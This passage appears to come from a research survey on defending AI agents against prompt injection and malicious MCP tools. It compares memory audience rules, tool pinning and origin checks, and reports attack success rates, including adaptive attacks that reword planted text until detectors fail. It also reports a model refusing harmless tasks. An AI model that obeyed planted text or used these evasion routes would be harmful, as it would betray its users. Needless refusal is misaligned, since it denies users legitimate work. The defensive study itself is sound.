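Here *V*(*C*) is the set of people in the current conversation, Aud(*F*) is the set who were present originally, and ⊆ means that everyone in the first set is also in the second. Ana's news has the audience {owner, Ana}. The group chat also includes Ben, so the host leaves the news out. When Ana talks to the owner alone, the host may include something the whole group heard. If the host can't tell who is present, it adds only public information.

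In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context, and the host fell back to public information in all 16 cases that called for it. Liu acknowledges that the first result is true by construction. The rule tests set membership, so the experiment could only show that the software applies it correctly. A review of every route by which the software fetches memories was more informative. It found one kind of item that the rule couldn't handle, summaries about a person or thing that combine facts from several conversations. The software withholds those from everyone except the owner.

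The rule sometimes hides too much. If Ana and Ben each separately told the owner about the same reorganisation, the assistant can't mention it when all three meet.

The rule also leaves two large gaps. First, it limits where a planted memory can appear, but the owner is part of every audience, so the owner's own assistant can still read the planted text and obey it. Second, it checks who is in the conversation, but not who the agent's actions will reach. In the calendar example from Doshi and colleagues, the owner is alone with the agent, so the rule lets the agent read about the medical appointment, and the agent can then mention it in an email to colleagues. Preventing this requires a check on the outgoing email.

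### Fixed tool lists, pinned descriptions and verified origin

Three simpler defences control which tools reach the context. With a fixed list, the host loads only tools that someone has reviewed. With pinning, the host stores a fingerprint of each approved description and refuses the tool if the text changes. Origin verification confirms who published a tool. The table compares how these defences handle each way a bad tool can arrive.

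| Attack | Fixed list | Pinned description | Verified origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server adds a new tool during a task | Stops it | Stops it if the host also requires approval for new tools | No effect |
| A server rewrites an approved description, as in the WhatsApp case | No effect if the list contains only names | Stops it | No effect |
| An impostor uses a known company's name, as with `postmark-mcp` | Depends on the reviewer | No effect | Stops it |
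| The description was malicious from the start | Depends on the reviewer | No effect | No effect if the publisher is the attacker |
| The server's code changes but its description doesn't | No effect | No effect | No effect if the publisher is the attacker |

The cases in the last two rows are the hardest to defend against. ContextLeak's descriptions got past nearly every detector, and a human reviewer might miss them too. Pinning the code as well would cover the last case, but only for software on the user's own machine.

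A fixed list loses the main benefit of dynamic discovery. Pinning requires a review of every update, even harmless ones, and offers no protection if reviewers approve the changes automatically.

There is little experimental evidence for these defences. The nearest test is of Tool Filter, which Costa and colleagues compared with FIDES. In Tool Filter, a model reads the user's request and removes tools the task won't need before the agent reads any outside text. This reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20. However, the attacks came through emails and web pages, and none of the tools were malicious. The result therefore supports shorter tool lists but doesn't show that they keep out malicious tools. There seems to be no comparable test of pinning or origin checks, and the argument for them is based on how they work.

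Doshi and colleagues would go further and require every MCP tool to declare what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. They tested this in a formal model of the calendar agent. The checking software quickly found a sequence of steps that leaked private data when there were no rules, but found none once the rules were added. The model assumed that tools were labelled honestly, which the researchers expect of a company's own tools. Tools from an open market would need certification or a trusted vendor.

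### How well the models resist by themselves

Everything so far assumes that the model may obey planted text, but recent models do this much less often than older ones. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Zero successes in 949 attacks is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% for attacks of this type. In the July 2026 tool-poisoning tests, 0.4% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

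A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model resists attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a rate of 2.1%, but it completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may have been unable to carry out many of the attackers' instructions. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in this benchmark. The researchers suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks, in which case it might be less cautious in normal use.

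The attacks were also fixed, whereas a real attacker can rewrite one that fails. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. They cite a large study with adaptive attackers in which some attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested.

Ma and colleagues measured how much adapting helps an attacker. Over six rounds, a model rewords the planted text, with feedback only on whether each attempt worked. The table shows the attack success rate against four defences protecting GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard and ProtectAI detect suspicious text, DataFilter removes it, and DRIFT restricts the agent to a plan but uses a model to judge conflicts.

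| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard appeared to stop every attack until the attacker was allowed six attempts. PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the agent's useful work by a quarter to a half, because they removed text that the tasks required. CaMeL was more robust because it doesn't rely on recognising attacks, so rewording an attack doesn't help the attacker as long as CaMeL's policies are correct.

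The test used an old and rather vulnerable model. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time even with no defence, and adapting it to DRIFT raised the rate from 0.3% to 1.5%. Six rounds is also a small effort. Ma and colleagues cite other work in which attackers with full knowledge of a defence and plenty of computing power broke many published defences more than 90% of the time.

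Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. Against PIGuard, the adapted attack succeeded in 17.3% of tasks where the user had specified everything and in 54.2% of those where the user had left the choice of action to an email or web page. In the second kind of task, the planted text can be just another item on a to-do list and doesn't have to look like an instruction to an AI.

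Adding warnings to the prompt is a weak substitute for training. Pirch and colleagues note that agents such as OpenClaw usually load security guidance along with their other instructions, but nothing outside the model enforces it, and later text in the context can override it.

### Asking the user

Human approval is the last defence in many of these systems, and IsolateGPT depends on it almost completely. Users can catch only what the approval dialog displays, as the WhatsApp and `postmark-mcp` cases showed.

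People also stop reading approval prompts when they see too many, and Costa and colleagues and Doshi and colleagues both warn of this fatigue. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the user will see a malicious one about every 200 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. None of the experiments on these systems measured how often tired users approve an attack, which is the number that matters most for IsolateGPT.

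Asking users for permission less often would probably help more than making the requests clearer. Doshi and colleagues sort actions into four groups. For the calendar agent, the software blocks private details from emails unless the user has authorised sharing them, always requires a notification after a meeting moves, and sends the first notification without asking. It asks the user only about doubtful cases, such as whether a colleague may know the reason for the change.

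A host that tracks labels could also tell the user where data came from when it asks for approval. When the assistant is about to pay the deposit for the Oslo hotel, an ordinary dialog shows an amount and an account number that the user cannot check. A host using CaMeL or FIDES could add that the account number came from an unknown sender's newsletter, if it had kept the label when it saved the number to memory a month earlier.
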